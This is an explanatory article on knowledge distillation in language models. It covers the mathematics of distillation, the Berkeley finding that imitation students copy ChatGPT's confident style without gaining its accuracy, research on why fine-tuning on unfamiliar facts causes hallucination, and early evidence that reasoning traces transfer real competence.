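# Distilled Language Models That Copy a Teacher's Style Without Its Competence

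## How distillation works and how style and competence are measured

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. Companies distil their own large models into small ones that cost less to run. Some also distil competitors' models, which they can access only through queries. A student language model soon sounds like its teacher, but researchers disagree about whether it also gains the teacher's knowledge and problem-solving ability.

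In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) give an example of a student model that copied its teacher's style but got the content wrong. They trained LLaMA, an open language model from Meta, on answers written by OpenAI's ChatGPT, then asked both models how actor-critic algorithms improve on REINFORCE. These are reinforcement learning methods, in which a program learns from rewards. Actor-critic methods add a critic, a component that estimates how promising a situation is, which makes learning steadier. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and had an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary. The student's answer had the same structure and assured tone, but Gudibande and colleagues judged it completely inaccurate. Its first bullet point, for example, described standard REINFORCE as using a separate critic for each action, when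 standard REINFORCE has no critic.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating. Pretraining sets the model's parameters, its adjustable numbers, by making it predict the next token across a very large body of text. The leading models are trained on several trillion words, according to Toner (2026), *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. After pretraining, a model can continue almost any document, but it often fails to follow instructions.

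Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Most distillation of language models happens at this stage, on a student that has already been pretrained. The student before distillation is called the starting model, and any claimed gain must be measured against it. Starting models vary. Gudibande and colleagues began with LLaMA straight from pretraining, before it had learned to respond like a chat assistant. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, began with models whose developers had already fine-tuned them to follow instructions, so a teacher had less to add to that skill.

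### Four signals a teacher can give

The richest signal is the teacher's full set of probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave distillation its name while working on image and speech recognition. A classifier normally learns from a bare label: this picture shows a BMW. A trained teacher also assigns small probabilities to the wrong labels, and these are informative. It may give "garbage truck" very little probability, but still many times more than "carrot". To make such small numbers count in training, Hinton and colleagues softened them with a temperature T:

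qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the teacher's raw score for label i, and a higher T gives a flatter distribution. In one experiment, the student's training images included no handwritten 3s. It could learn about 3s only from the probabilities the teacher assigned to images of other digits. After its built-in bias against 3s was corrected, the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

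A language model treats each possible next token as a label. Write c for the text so far, q(a | c) for the teacher's probability of token a, and π(a | c) for the student's. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, write the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, as

L(c) = −Σₐ q(a | c) log π(a | c) = H(q) + D(q ‖ π)

H(q) is the entropy of the teacher's distribution, a measure of its spread, and nothing the student does can change it. Training therefore works entirely on the other term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

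D(q ‖ π) = Σₐ q(a | c) log [ q(a | c) / π(a | c) ]

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the student gives each 0.5. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37. Swapping the two models gives about 0.51, so the order matters. Forward KL, which puts the teacher first, penalises the student for giving too little probability to tokens the teacher might produce, while reverse KL, which puts the student first, penalises it for producing tokens to which the teacher gives low probability.

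Written text is a poorer signal and a far more convenient one. The teacher answers a prompt x with the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, and the student learns to predict them in order:

L(x, y) = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over the teacher's tokens only, so the student isn't trained to predict the prompt. This is imitation, the most common form of distillation. With unlimited samples of the teacher's answers, the average loss again equals an entropy plus a forward KL divergence, this time between distributions over whole answers. Training on unlimited text would therefore, in principle, lead to the same result as training on the full probabilities. But a real training set has a limited number of answers, and each position shows only the token the teacher happened to choose, not how likely the alternatives were.

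A teacher can also act as a judge, comparing two answers to the same prompt and picking the better one. The answers need not come from the teacher, and each choice gives at most one bit of information. In preference distillation, developers use many of these choices to train the student. They either fit a separate scoring model to the choices and reward the student for high scores, or use direct preference optimization, which skips the scoring model and trains the student on the pairs directly.

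The remaining signal is a score on what the student itself has written. Imitation has a weakness here: the student practises on the teacher's sentences but must later continue its own. If it takes a wrong step in a calculation, the teacher's model solution has nothing to offer about how to go on from there. Song and Zheng trace the problem to earlier work on imitation learning, in which a small error rate ε per step can cost as much as εT² over T steps in the worst case, so that doubling the length quadruples the possible damage. On-policy distillation lets the student write the answer and has the teacher score it token by token. The usual objective, as *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) sets it out, is reverse KL averaged over answers that the student samples:

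L = E [ D( π(· | x) ‖ q(· | x) ) ]

In the version that needs the least compute, the score for a token is log(q / π), where q is the teacher's probability for the token and π is the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.40 and the teacher gave it 0.02, the token scores about −3, and training makes the student less likely to produce it. The scores depend on how well the teacher can judge text it would not have written itself, and Song and Zheng report cases in which the student's early mistakes make the teacher's predictions less reliable too.

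### What an outsider can obtain

Anyone who has the teacher's parameters can use all four signals, and researchers call distillation with this access white-box distillation. A company can do it with its own model, and anyone can do it with an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download. A customer who pays for access through an application programming interface (API) sends in text and gets text back, and training a student on that text is called black-box distillation.

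Any customer can thus obtain text, and can also obtain verdicts by asking for them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic says DeepSeek's share included tasks in which Claude scored answers against a rubric, a list of criteria.

Outsiders mostly cannot get a teacher's probabilities. OpenAI does not supply log-probabilities for its reasoning models, according to an error message a user quotes in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on the company's developer forum. Some older and smaller models do provide them. Another thread, *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, includes a working request for GPT-4.1 nano's 20 most likely tokens at each position. But that request covers tokens the teacher writes, and on-policy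 distillation needs the teacher's probabilities for tokens the student wrote. An outsider can get only a grade for the student's whole answer. Chi and colleagues partly worked around this by training another model to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, then rewarding the student for answers that looked like the teacher's.

These limits help explain why the meaning of "distillation" has shifted. Hinton and colleagues used it to mean matching a teacher's probabilities. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that API customers cannot do this, and describes present-day distillation as a kind of synthetic data, in which developers collect a stronger model's outputs and train on them. Toner gave the Senate much the same account, adding that developers want large volumes of good training text and that a strong model can produce it automatically.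 American security agencies now use the old technical name for the new practice. MeriTalk reported that in September 2026 they warned of "knowledge distillation" campaigns in which Chinese companies had drawn billions of tokens from American models. Large laboratories still make heavy use of teachers' probabilities. *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4, Qwen3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra among the models that developers trained on-policy against their own teachers.

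### Measuring style and competence

Style is how an answer is presented, including its fluency, tone, confidence, length, layout and typical phrases. Most of these features can be counted. Gudibande and colleagues measured how often the student wrote a list where ChatGPT had written one, how closely the lengths of the two models' answers correlated, and how many words the answers shared. For tone, they asked GPT-4 whether an answer sounded authoritative. Because ChatGPT's answers to the same prompt vary, they also compared a second ChatGPT answer with the first to get a realistic ceiling for each measure.

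Such counts measure resemblance to the teacher, which is different from quality, even in presentation. Chi and colleagues compared two students of GPT-5-Chat, using GPT-4o as the grader. They found that the student sharing more short word sequences with the teacher received lower scores.

Competence is how often a model answers correctly or completes its tasks, as judged by a check that ignores presentation. Natural Questions, a set of factual questions answerable from Wikipedia, compares the model's answer with a reference answer. HumanEval, a programming test, runs the code the model writes. Some checks ignore presentation better than others. A strict match against a reference answer can reject a correct answer given in a chatty paragraph, so a student that has picked up a conversational style may score lower only because of how it phrases its answers.

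A single formula puts both kinds of measure on one scale:

gap closed = (student − starting model) / (teacher − starting model)

A value of 0% means distillation changed nothing, 100% means the student matched its teacher, and a negative value means the student got worse. The table applies the formula to results from Gudibande and colleagues. In the style rows, the teacher's figure comes from comparing the second ChatGPT answer with the first, and the student is the model trained on the most data.

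| Measure | Starting model | Student | Teacher | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list where ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% | 97% |
| Writes a summary paragraph where ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% | 87% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 94% |
| Sounds authoritative to GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| Natural Questions accuracy, after training on general conversations | 20% | 15% | 31% | −45% |
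| Natural Questions accuracy, after training on similar questions | 20% | 27% | 31% | 64% |

The last two rows differ only in the training data. One student learned from a broad mix of conversations that people had posted online, and the other from about 6,000 short factual questions and answers that ChatGPT generated to resemble those in the test, Natural Questions. Natural Questions was therefore a supported task for the second student, meaning that the distillation data represented that kind of task well. Interpreting a competence score requires knowing whether the task was supported.

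The formula is also useful only when the teacher scores clearly higher than the starting model. One student in the work of Chi and colleagues rose from 50.0 to 52.1 when graded by GPT-4o, while its teacher scored 51.7. The student therefore closed 124% of the gap, though it gained only 2.1 points.

### Paired comparison

Many questions have no answer key, and for these evaluators rely on paired comparison. A rater, who may be a person or a language model acting as judge, sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. To rank many models at once, evaluators commonly fit the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor a score s and sets

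P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

The chance of winning depends only on the difference between scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% with a one-point lead and 88% with a two-point lead. Fitting means choosing the scores that make the observed verdicts most probable. Preference distillation uses the same formula, with a score for each answer, to turn verdicts into training signals. Chi and colleagues also used it for the model that distinguished the teacher from the student.

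The formula does not include the reason a rater preferred an answer. Suppose that, for some group of raters, polish adds 1.5 points to an answer's score and correctness adds 1.0. A polished wrong answer then leads a plain correct one by half a point and wins 62% of the time. The same raters would choose the correct answer 73% of the time if both were equally polished. Their verdicts would therefore rank a fluent student that is often wrong above a plain model that is right, even though they care about correctness.

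### Three views of what the student gains

One view is that distillation transfers style but leaves competence roughly where pretraining put it, except on tasks the distillation data supports. A second is that a student acquires real competence from its teacher if the data is suitable and the training signal is good enough. A third is that the student copies a form, such as working through a problem in steps, which brings out ability the starting model already had. The views differ on how much of the gap between student and teacher closes on tasks unlike the distillation data, and on whether a student ever solves problems that its starting model could not solve in any number of attempts. They also differ on whether the teacher's reasoning has to be correct, since a student could learn a form from flawed examples.

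## The view that imitation copies style and leaves competence behind

In early 2023 several groups fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that these students were nearly as good as their teacher. Vicuna's developers claimed that it had 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and Google's Bard. Gudibande and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, tested such claims and concluded that models trained this way copy ChatGPT's style but gain little of its competence. Their paper, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, first appeared in May 2023, and the conference version (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) added tests of mathematics and summarisation.

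The study is the main evidence for the view that distillation transfers only style. Supporters can also explain why training on a teacher's text would favour style, and some argue that copying a better-informed teacher makes a student less truthful.

### The Berkeley study

The students started as GPT-2, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, or as LLaMA with 7 billion or 13 billion. For broad imitation, the researchers used ChatGPT answers that users had already posted online, so they did not need to query the model. They took about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a site for sharing chats, 27,000 answers from a research collection, and 10,000 exchanges from public Discord channels. Training sets ranged from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens, and the researchers trained each student on its set for one pass.

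For the human ratings, 71 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers compared students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts without knowing which model had written which. Three workers judged each pair, with the option of calling it equal, and the majority decided. The researchers left out coding prompts and prompts in other languages, which they thought crowd workers could not review reliably. About 70% of the 13-billion-parameter student's answers were rated equal to or better than ChatGPT's. This figure is not a win rate because it includes ties, so a rater who saw no difference between the models would have produced 100%.

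The students trained on these conversations did no better than their starting models on the study's benchmarks of knowledge, coding and problem solving. The first version of the study used Natural Questions, HumanEval and MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects), and the conference version added GSM8K (school mathematics problems). Training on more conversations left accuracy flat or lowered it, and crowd ratings levelled off early. A larger starting model raised both ratings and accuracy, so Gudibande and colleagues advised developers of open models to work on pretraining instead of collecting more of ChatGPT's output.

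The table gives their results on Natural Questions and news summarisation, and shows how much of the gap each student closed. The summary score, ROUGE-1, measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. The targeted data for Natural Questions was the set of about 6,000 short questions and answers described earlier. For summarisation, it was ChatGPT's summaries of 200,000 passages from a different collection.

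| Starting model | Imitation data | Natural Questions | Gap closed | News summaries | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | None | 17 | | 22.1 | |
| LLaMA 7B | Broad conversations | 10 | −50% | 28.7 | 37% |
| LLaMA 7B | Targeted | 22 | 36% | 29.2 | 40% |
| LLaMA 13B | None | 20 | | 27.3 | |
| LLaMA 13B | Broad conversations | 15 | −45% | 30.7 | 27% |
| LLaMA 13B | Targeted | 27 | 64% | 33.6 | 50% |
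| ChatGPT | | 31 | | 39.9 | |

Broad imitation lowered accuracy on Natural Questions but improved the summaries. A summariser can take its facts from the article, while a model answering a factual question has to have learned them already. Summarisation was a small part of the training data, about 4% of a sample of ShareGPT requests, and ROUGE-1 rewards suitable length and wording as well as good selection of content. The summaries are therefore an exception to the claim that broad imitation improves only style, but they don't show that the students gained any knowledge.

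The drop on Natural Questions may overstate the damage, since the test accepted only exact matches and these students had just learned to write like a chatbot. Gudibande and colleagues suspected a conflict between the conversational data and the benchmarks. But accuracy did not rise on MMLU either, and wordiness can't explain that result because the researchers compared the probabilities that the student gave to the answer letters.

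The student quickly learned the teacher's style. The next table applies the same formula to the 13-billion-parameter student after different amounts of training, with a second ChatGPT answer as the ceiling.

| Style measure | 20M tokens | 80M tokens | 150M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list where ChatGPT does | 53% | 77% | 97% |
| Writes a summary paragraph where ChatGPT does | 72% | 75% | 87% |
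| Shares words with ChatGPT's answer | 70% | 75% | 77% |
| Matches the length of ChatGPT's answer | 79% | 94% | 94% |
| Sounds authoritative to GPT-4 | 102% | 100% | 100% |

After the student had trained on 20 million tokens, GPT-4 rated 99% of its answers as authoritative in tone, compared with 98% of ChatGPT's. The student had matched ChatGPT's confident tone with less than a seventh of the data, but was no more accurate than before. Gudibande and colleagues think this is why the crowd ratings were so high, because raters who lacked expertise or time missed errors in confident, well-organised answers.

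### Why style comes first

The imitation loss gives equal weight to every token of the teacher's answer, and most tokens in a typical answer carry no particular fact. As an illustration, take an answer of 200 tokens, of which 10 state facts, such as names, dates and figures, and 190 make up the form: the opening, the connecting words, the list markers, the closing summary. Suppose the starting model has a loss of 2 nats on each form token and 4 nats on each factual one. (A nat is the unit of loss under natural logarithms. A loss of 2 nats means that the model gave the right token a probability of about 14%, and 4 nats means about 2%.) The total loss is

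190 × 2 + 10 × 4 = 420 nats

If training cuts the loss on form tokens to 0.5 nats and leaves the factual tokens alone, the total becomes

190 × 0.5 + 10 × 4 = 135 nats

The student has reduced its loss by 68% without learning any of the ten facts. If it had instead learned all ten perfectly and nothing about form, its loss would have fallen by only 40 nats, or about 10%.

Form also recurs across training examples. If half of 100,000 training answers contain a list, the student sees 50,000 examples of lists, and each one helps it write the next. The birth year of a minor novelist may come up only once, and learning it doesn't help with any other answer. ChatGPT had also learned far more from the web than LLaMA had, and Gudibande and colleagues thought it unreasonable to expect imitation data, with about a thousandth as much text as pretraining uses, to make up the difference.

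Competence includes methods, such as setting out an equation before solving it, as well as the separate facts considered in the illustration. A method recurs across examples much as a list format does. The argument therefore gives strong reason to expect that imitation will transfer little factual knowledge, but weaker reason to expect the same of methods.

A falling loss is therefore poor evidence of growing competence. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) makes the same distinction in a mathematical analysis of distillation, in which a student can move closer to its teacher while its error on the real task stops falling. One cause in that analysis is a teacher that is wrong. In the Berkeley study, accuracy stalled even though the teacher was usually better informed than the student.

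Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) give direct evidence in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* that light fine-tuning mostly changes form. They fine-tuned several open models on instructions and answers, some written by people and some by ChatGPT. At each token of a tuned model's answers, they checked what the starting model would have written. They compared full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's parameters, with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added ones. After LoRA, the tuned model mostly wrote what the starting model would have written. The differences were largest in the first 5% of each sentence and mainly involved words such as "However" and "typically". Increasing the training set from 1,000 examples to 52,000 or 326,000 did not significantly improve quality.

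Full fine-tuning changed tokens throughout the sentence, so those students did absorb content from their training data, but it did not make them more accurate. Models tuned with LoRA on 1,000 examples scored higher for factual accuracy than models fully tuned on 326,000. On medical questions, a model tuned with LoRA on 1,000 general examples beat one fully tuned on 52,000 medical examples. GPT-4 assigned these scores, on a scale of 1 to 5, so they are less reliable than a check against an answer key. Ghosh and colleagues limit their conclusions to general-purpose data and say that data designed to teach step-by-step reasoning may produce different results.

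### The argument that imitation teaches guessing

If imitation merely failed to add knowledge, a student would at worst stay as accurate as its starting model. A further argument holds that copying a better-informed teacher trains the student to make things up. Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, gave an early version, about models that imitate human experts. Suppose the expert knows something, h, that the student doesn't. The student can only learn the overall distribution of the expert's behaviour x, averaged over what h might be:

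P(x) = Σₕ P(x | h) P(h)

Sampling from this distribution is equivalent to picking a value of h at random, using the probabilities the student assigns, and then acting as if that value had been observed. The student's output therefore rests on a guess about the missing information but is as confident as the expert's.

Birth years again serve as an example, with invented numbers. The teacher answers every question about them flatly and correctly. For one novelist, the student can only narrow the year to 1950, 1951 or 1952, with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. If those probabilities are accurate on average, the student minimizes its loss by giving each year with exactly that probability. Its answers will then be wrong at least 60% of the time and never sound unsure. Any probability it gave to "I don't know" would raise the loss, because the teacher never wrote it.

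Gao notes that the developer gets no warning when this happens. The same problem arises when teacher and student have the same information but different abilities. A student that copies an expert at mental arithmetic will use a calculator as rarely as the expert does, even though the student needs it more often. A student that knows more than its teacher in some area will learn to hide that extra knowledge.

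In 2023 John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the argument to chatbots in a talk. According to The Decoder, he compared a pretrained model to a graph of stored facts and fine-tuning to learning a function that reads from it. Training on a question about the genre of *Star Wars* teaches the model to look up the answer if the graph contains it. But if the graph lacks the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo, training on a question about that title teaches the model to state an answer it doesn't have. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's output would therefore hallucinate more, stating more falsehoods as fact.

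Goldberg (2023) worked through the same reasoning in an essay. When the training data contains an answer the student hasn't already learned, the student may memorise that one answer, which is harmless but not much use, or it may learn to make up answers in general. Goldberg concluded that open models trained on GPT's output, having learned a different set of facts from their teacher, will invent answers to questions that only the teacher can answer and may decline to answer questions that only they can. He thought fixing this required reinforcement learning, in which the student generates its own answers and loses reward for false ones. He did not expect the problem in tasks such as summarising, where the given text supplies the facts. This matches the Berkeley results, in which broad imitation improved summaries but not factual answers.

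Gudibande and colleagues endorsed the argument in their discussion and concluded that, if the teacher's knowledge is the problem, it may be better not to imitate stronger models at all.

### Experiments on guessing

The argument is that the student will learn to answer questions even when it doesn't know the answers. A stronger claim is that this habit spreads, so the student also gets worse on questions it used to answer correctly. The evidence for the two claims is different.

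Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested the claim about unanswerable questions. They proposed that fine-tuning teaches a model one all-purpose "blind guess" for unfamiliar questions, namely the distribution of answers that gives the lowest total loss across the unfamiliar training examples:

P_unf = arg min_P Σ L(P, sᵢ)

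The sum includes only the unfamiliar examples, and sᵢ is the training target for example i. Since P doesn't depend on the question, the theory predicts that changing the answers to the unfamiliar training examples will change the model's answers to new unfamiliar questions in the same way.

Two multiple-choice experiments tested this on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. In the first, the correct answers were spread evenly over A to D. In the second, every unfamiliar training question had B or C as its answer. Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As questions became less familiar, the first model drifted towards equal odds on all four letters, and the second drifted towards an even split between B and C.

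A similar experiment used TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. A model trained on the correct answer to every question gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. A model trained to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions also did so for new unfamiliar questions. A third model was trained on just as many "I don't know" examples, but they were assigned at random, and it hedged about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. Examples of doubt can therefore teach a student when to hedge only if they cover questions the student itself can't answer, and a teacher writing from its own knowledge can't identify those questions.

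These results support the argument as it applies to unanswerable questions, but they don't support Goldberg's view that only reinforcement learning can fix the problem. Relabelling worked with ordinary supervised training if developers first tested what the starting model knew. Reinforcement learning worked only with the right rewards. Kang and colleagues gave a model +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. When declining also scored −3, a guess could never score lower than declining, and the model guessed. When declining scored 0, the model increasingly declined. Guessing then had a higher expected score than declining only if the chance p of being right satisfied 2p − 3(1 − p) > 0, that is, p > 60%.

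They also found that text from a better-informed model can mislead a reward model, which scores a student's answers during reinforcement learning. They trained one reward model on biographies and plot summaries by GPT-3.5 and another on texts by the Llama student itself. An automatic checker labelled the facts in both sets. The reward model trained on GPT-3.5's texts greatly overrated unfamiliar claims. Students trained with it wrote biographies in which 53% of the facts were true, compared with 64% with the other reward model. For plot summaries, the figures were 54% and 80%.

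The main evidence that errors spread to known facts comes from Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*. They used one of Google's PaLM 2 models, straight from pretraining, and short factual questions such as where a place is or who founded a company. They collected 170 answers to each question, using ten different prompts, and classed the fact as unknown if none was correct. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

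The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. At the best stopping point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference to accuracy at that stage. By 50 passes it had learned everything, and the unknown examples had become harmful. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a straight-line formula to the results:

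accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the known and unknown examples the model has learned, each as a fraction of the training set. If half the set is unknown, learning all the unknown examples should therefore lower the score by about 4 points. The measured score fell 4.2 points, from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes.

Training only on unknown facts did the most harm. Accuracy fell from 37.5% at the best stopping point to 25.8% after 50 passes through the data. On questions that the starting model had reliably answered correctly, it fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Learning new facts about where places are could also cause errors on other kinds of questions, such as who founded what.

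Relabelling unknown examples as "I don't know" prevented the decline and led to far fewer errors, but the model also left some questions unanswered that it could have answered correctly. With the half-unknown training set, the model trained on relabelled examples answered 58.7% of test questions at the best stopping point and got 61.8% of those right. That is about 36% of all questions right and 22% wrong, compared with 43% right and 57% wrong for the model trained on true answers.

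One result in the same work counts against the strictest version of the style-only view. A model trained on facts it had answered correctly only some of the time scored 43.6%, while a model trained on facts it had always answered correctly scored 40.5%. The answers had the same format in both sets, so fine-tuning had affected how much stored knowledge the model could use. This goes beyond the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that fine-tuning teaches a model little more than the style or format of its answers. The result also suggests that targeted imitation may have succeeded in the Berkeley study because the students learned to retrieve what LLaMA already contained, in the short form the test required, and took few facts from ChatGPT.

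Gekhman and colleagues tested a single model on short answers from a database, not on a teacher's text. They cite an experiment by Lin and colleagues that is closer to distillation. It used training text from a pretrained model and from a version of that model with access to retrieved documents, in effect a better-informed teacher. The student trained on the better-informed teacher's text was less factual than the one trained on the original model's text.

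Ghosh and colleagues found that a long, detailed style can itself lead a student to produce false details. They fully fine-tuned LLaMA 2 on LIMA, a set of 1,000 mostly long, expert answers. The student's answers often began correctly, then continued at the same length with made-up details once the model's knowledge ran out. When GPT-4 shortened the training answers first, the student made up less, but its answers had less depth. Expert reviewers traced 87% of 1,000 hallucinated phrases from fully tuned models to training examples on similar concepts. In an answer about the largest and shortest words in English, for instance, one model reused details from examples about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom. For models tuned with LoRA, 13.9% of hallucinated phrases were traced to such examples.

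This kind of borrowing is not quite guessing, and later research has looked at other causes. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes work by Sun and colleagues in which newly learned answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, concluded that a main cause is interference between new facts and similar old ones. After learning that Bergadena, an invented city, is in Greece, their model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the new place had a code for a name, such as Loc_fcfb42, the model's answers about real cities were unaffected, even after it learned many new facts. A general habit of guessing should have caused mistakes about real cities in both cases. This doesn't quite rule out such a habit, since a model might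 learn to guess only about names that look like codes.

The cause matters because interference can be reduced. Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation, in which a model acts as its own teacher, and their model learned the new facts while keeping the old ones. Other researchers have changed the training data, and *Stick to What You Know* (2026) lists several ways to do this: replacing the target answers with the starting model's own text, filtering out claims the model is uncertain about, and teaching the relevant facts through further pretraining before fine-tuning. The first two limit what a student can learn from a better-informed teacher, and the third tries to supply the knowledge the student lacks.

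Students distilled from recent reasoning models can also lose abilities they had before. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) examined problems that students had solved before distillation, by majority vote over several attempts, and failed afterwards. Some of the new answers were fluent but wrong, which the study attributes to overconfidence passed on by the teacher. Often the most common answer was wrong but at least one of 16 attempts was right, so the students had become less reliable but had not lost the ability entirely. In another group of failures, students kept correcting themselves without settling on an answer. The teachers reached the right answer 89–95% of the time when they continued from the same unfinished text. Because the study selected failures, it shows how distillation can do harm but not how often it does.

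Learned guessing probably does not explain the Berkeley students' lower scores on Natural Questions. Those students made only one pass through their data, and in the experiments of Gekhman and colleagues, unknown facts did not reduce accuracy even after 5 to 10 passes, because the model had barely begun to learn them. The change to a conversational style is a more likely cause. Learned guessing does fit the tone of the students' answers, since a student can learn to always answer confidently well before it has memorised any particular answer.

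### Limits of the Berkeley study

Gudibande and colleagues tested a narrow range of students. The largest had 13 billion parameters, and all of them started from models well behind ChatGPT. The researchers expected imitation to work worst when the gap between student and teacher was wide, and better when the starting model was strong.

The training sets were also small by later standards. The broad collection held roughly 100,000 ChatGPT outputs, and its makers did not choose the questions. The three companies that Anthropic accused in 2026 had, by its account, collected more than 16 million exchanges in total, about 160 times as many. The study found that accuracy did not improve between its smallest and largest sets of broad data, but that result doesn't show what would happen with a hundred times more data, or with questions that a developer picked to cover a student's weaknesses. The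 6,000 targeted examples are a reason for caution, because they raised the smaller LLaMA to 22% on Natural Questions, above the 20% that the larger LLaMA scored without any imitation. On that test, the targeted data helped more than nearly doubling the model's size.

The students learned only by imitation, without the teacher's probabilities, its comparisons of pairs of answers or its scores for their own writing. The researchers said that training on the teacher's feedback might change their conclusions. The data consisted of ordinary conversations, without the long reasoning traces that teachers began to produce later. A student trained mostly on finished answers has little chance to learn how its teacher reached them.

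The measurements have two problems. Gudibande and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT might have seen some benchmark questions during training, which would have raised its scores and exaggerated the gap. The crowd ratings and the benchmarks also covered different tasks. Raters saw general requests with the coding prompts removed, while the benchmarks tested coding, mathematics, exam questions and trivia. Nobody checked the 255 rated answers for accuracy, so some of the 70% may have been as good as they looked. The actor-critic answer shows that a polished answer can be wrong throughout, but it is only one example.

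The conference version states its conclusion more carefully. The 2023 abstract called imitation "a false promise" and said existing methods could close the gap only with an unwieldy amount of imitation data or better starting models. The 2024 abstract says imitation is useful for teaching a model to follow instructions and avoid toxic output, but that adding more imitation data is not enough by itself to close the gap.

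## The view that distillation transfers real competence

Other researchers think the Berkeley results were disappointing largely because the students' training data included so little of their teacher's working. In their view, a student becomes more competent when this data includes that working and covers the right tasks in enough depth, and improves further if it also trains on its own answers with the teacher's corrections. Most of the evidence dates from 2025 onwards, when developers began to distil reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer.

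### Early replies to the Berkeley study

In *Orca*, published in June 2023, Mukherjee, Mitra and colleagues at Microsoft tried to supply the missing reasoning. They told ChatGPT and GPT-4 to explain their answers step by step, then trained a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on about six million of the responses. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the model scored more than twice as high as Vicuna and about the same as ChatGPT. Orca had both fuller explanations and far more training data than Vicuna, so this comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the higher score.

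In *Mind's Mirror*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) kept the questions fixed and varied how much of the teacher's working the student was trained on. The teacher was GPT-3.5, and the student was T5-Base, a Google model with only 220 million parameters. In the fullest version, GPT-3.5 also checked its own explanations, and the student learned from the verdicts and the reasons for them. The table gives the student's accuracy, in per cent, when GPT-3.5 supplied all the training answers.

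| Training data | Arithmetic word problems | Commonsense questions | Whether one statement follows from another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 49.2 | 58.7 | 37.7 |
| Answers and one explanation each | 51.7 | 59.7 | 39.8 |
| Answers and five explanations each | 54.8 | 61.2 | 41.7 |
| Five explanations, with the teacher's checks | 60.3 | 61.9 | 44.3 |

The explanations and checks together added 11 points on arithmetic but only 3 on commonsense questions. The student learned to answer and to explain as separate tasks, so it could answer without first writing out any working.

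Liu and colleagues quoted the finding by Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley that imitation models copy ChatGPT's style but not its factuality, and replied that their own students had gained real capability. The two results are compatible, because Liu and colleagues trained and tested on the same three kinds of question, and Gudibande and colleagues had also found gains on tasks that the training data covered well. The newer experiment does show that, on such tasks, a student can learn more from explanations than from answers alone.

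### The DeepSeek-R1 students

The Chinese company DeepSeek released the reasoning model R1 in January 2025, together with several smaller student models. R1 owed its ability mainly to reinforcement learning. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company had its model attempt each problem 16 times and rewarded correct final answers in the required format, without prescribing how to reason. An early version, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 American competition math problems. The answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing is nearly useless. The finished R1 scored 79.8%.

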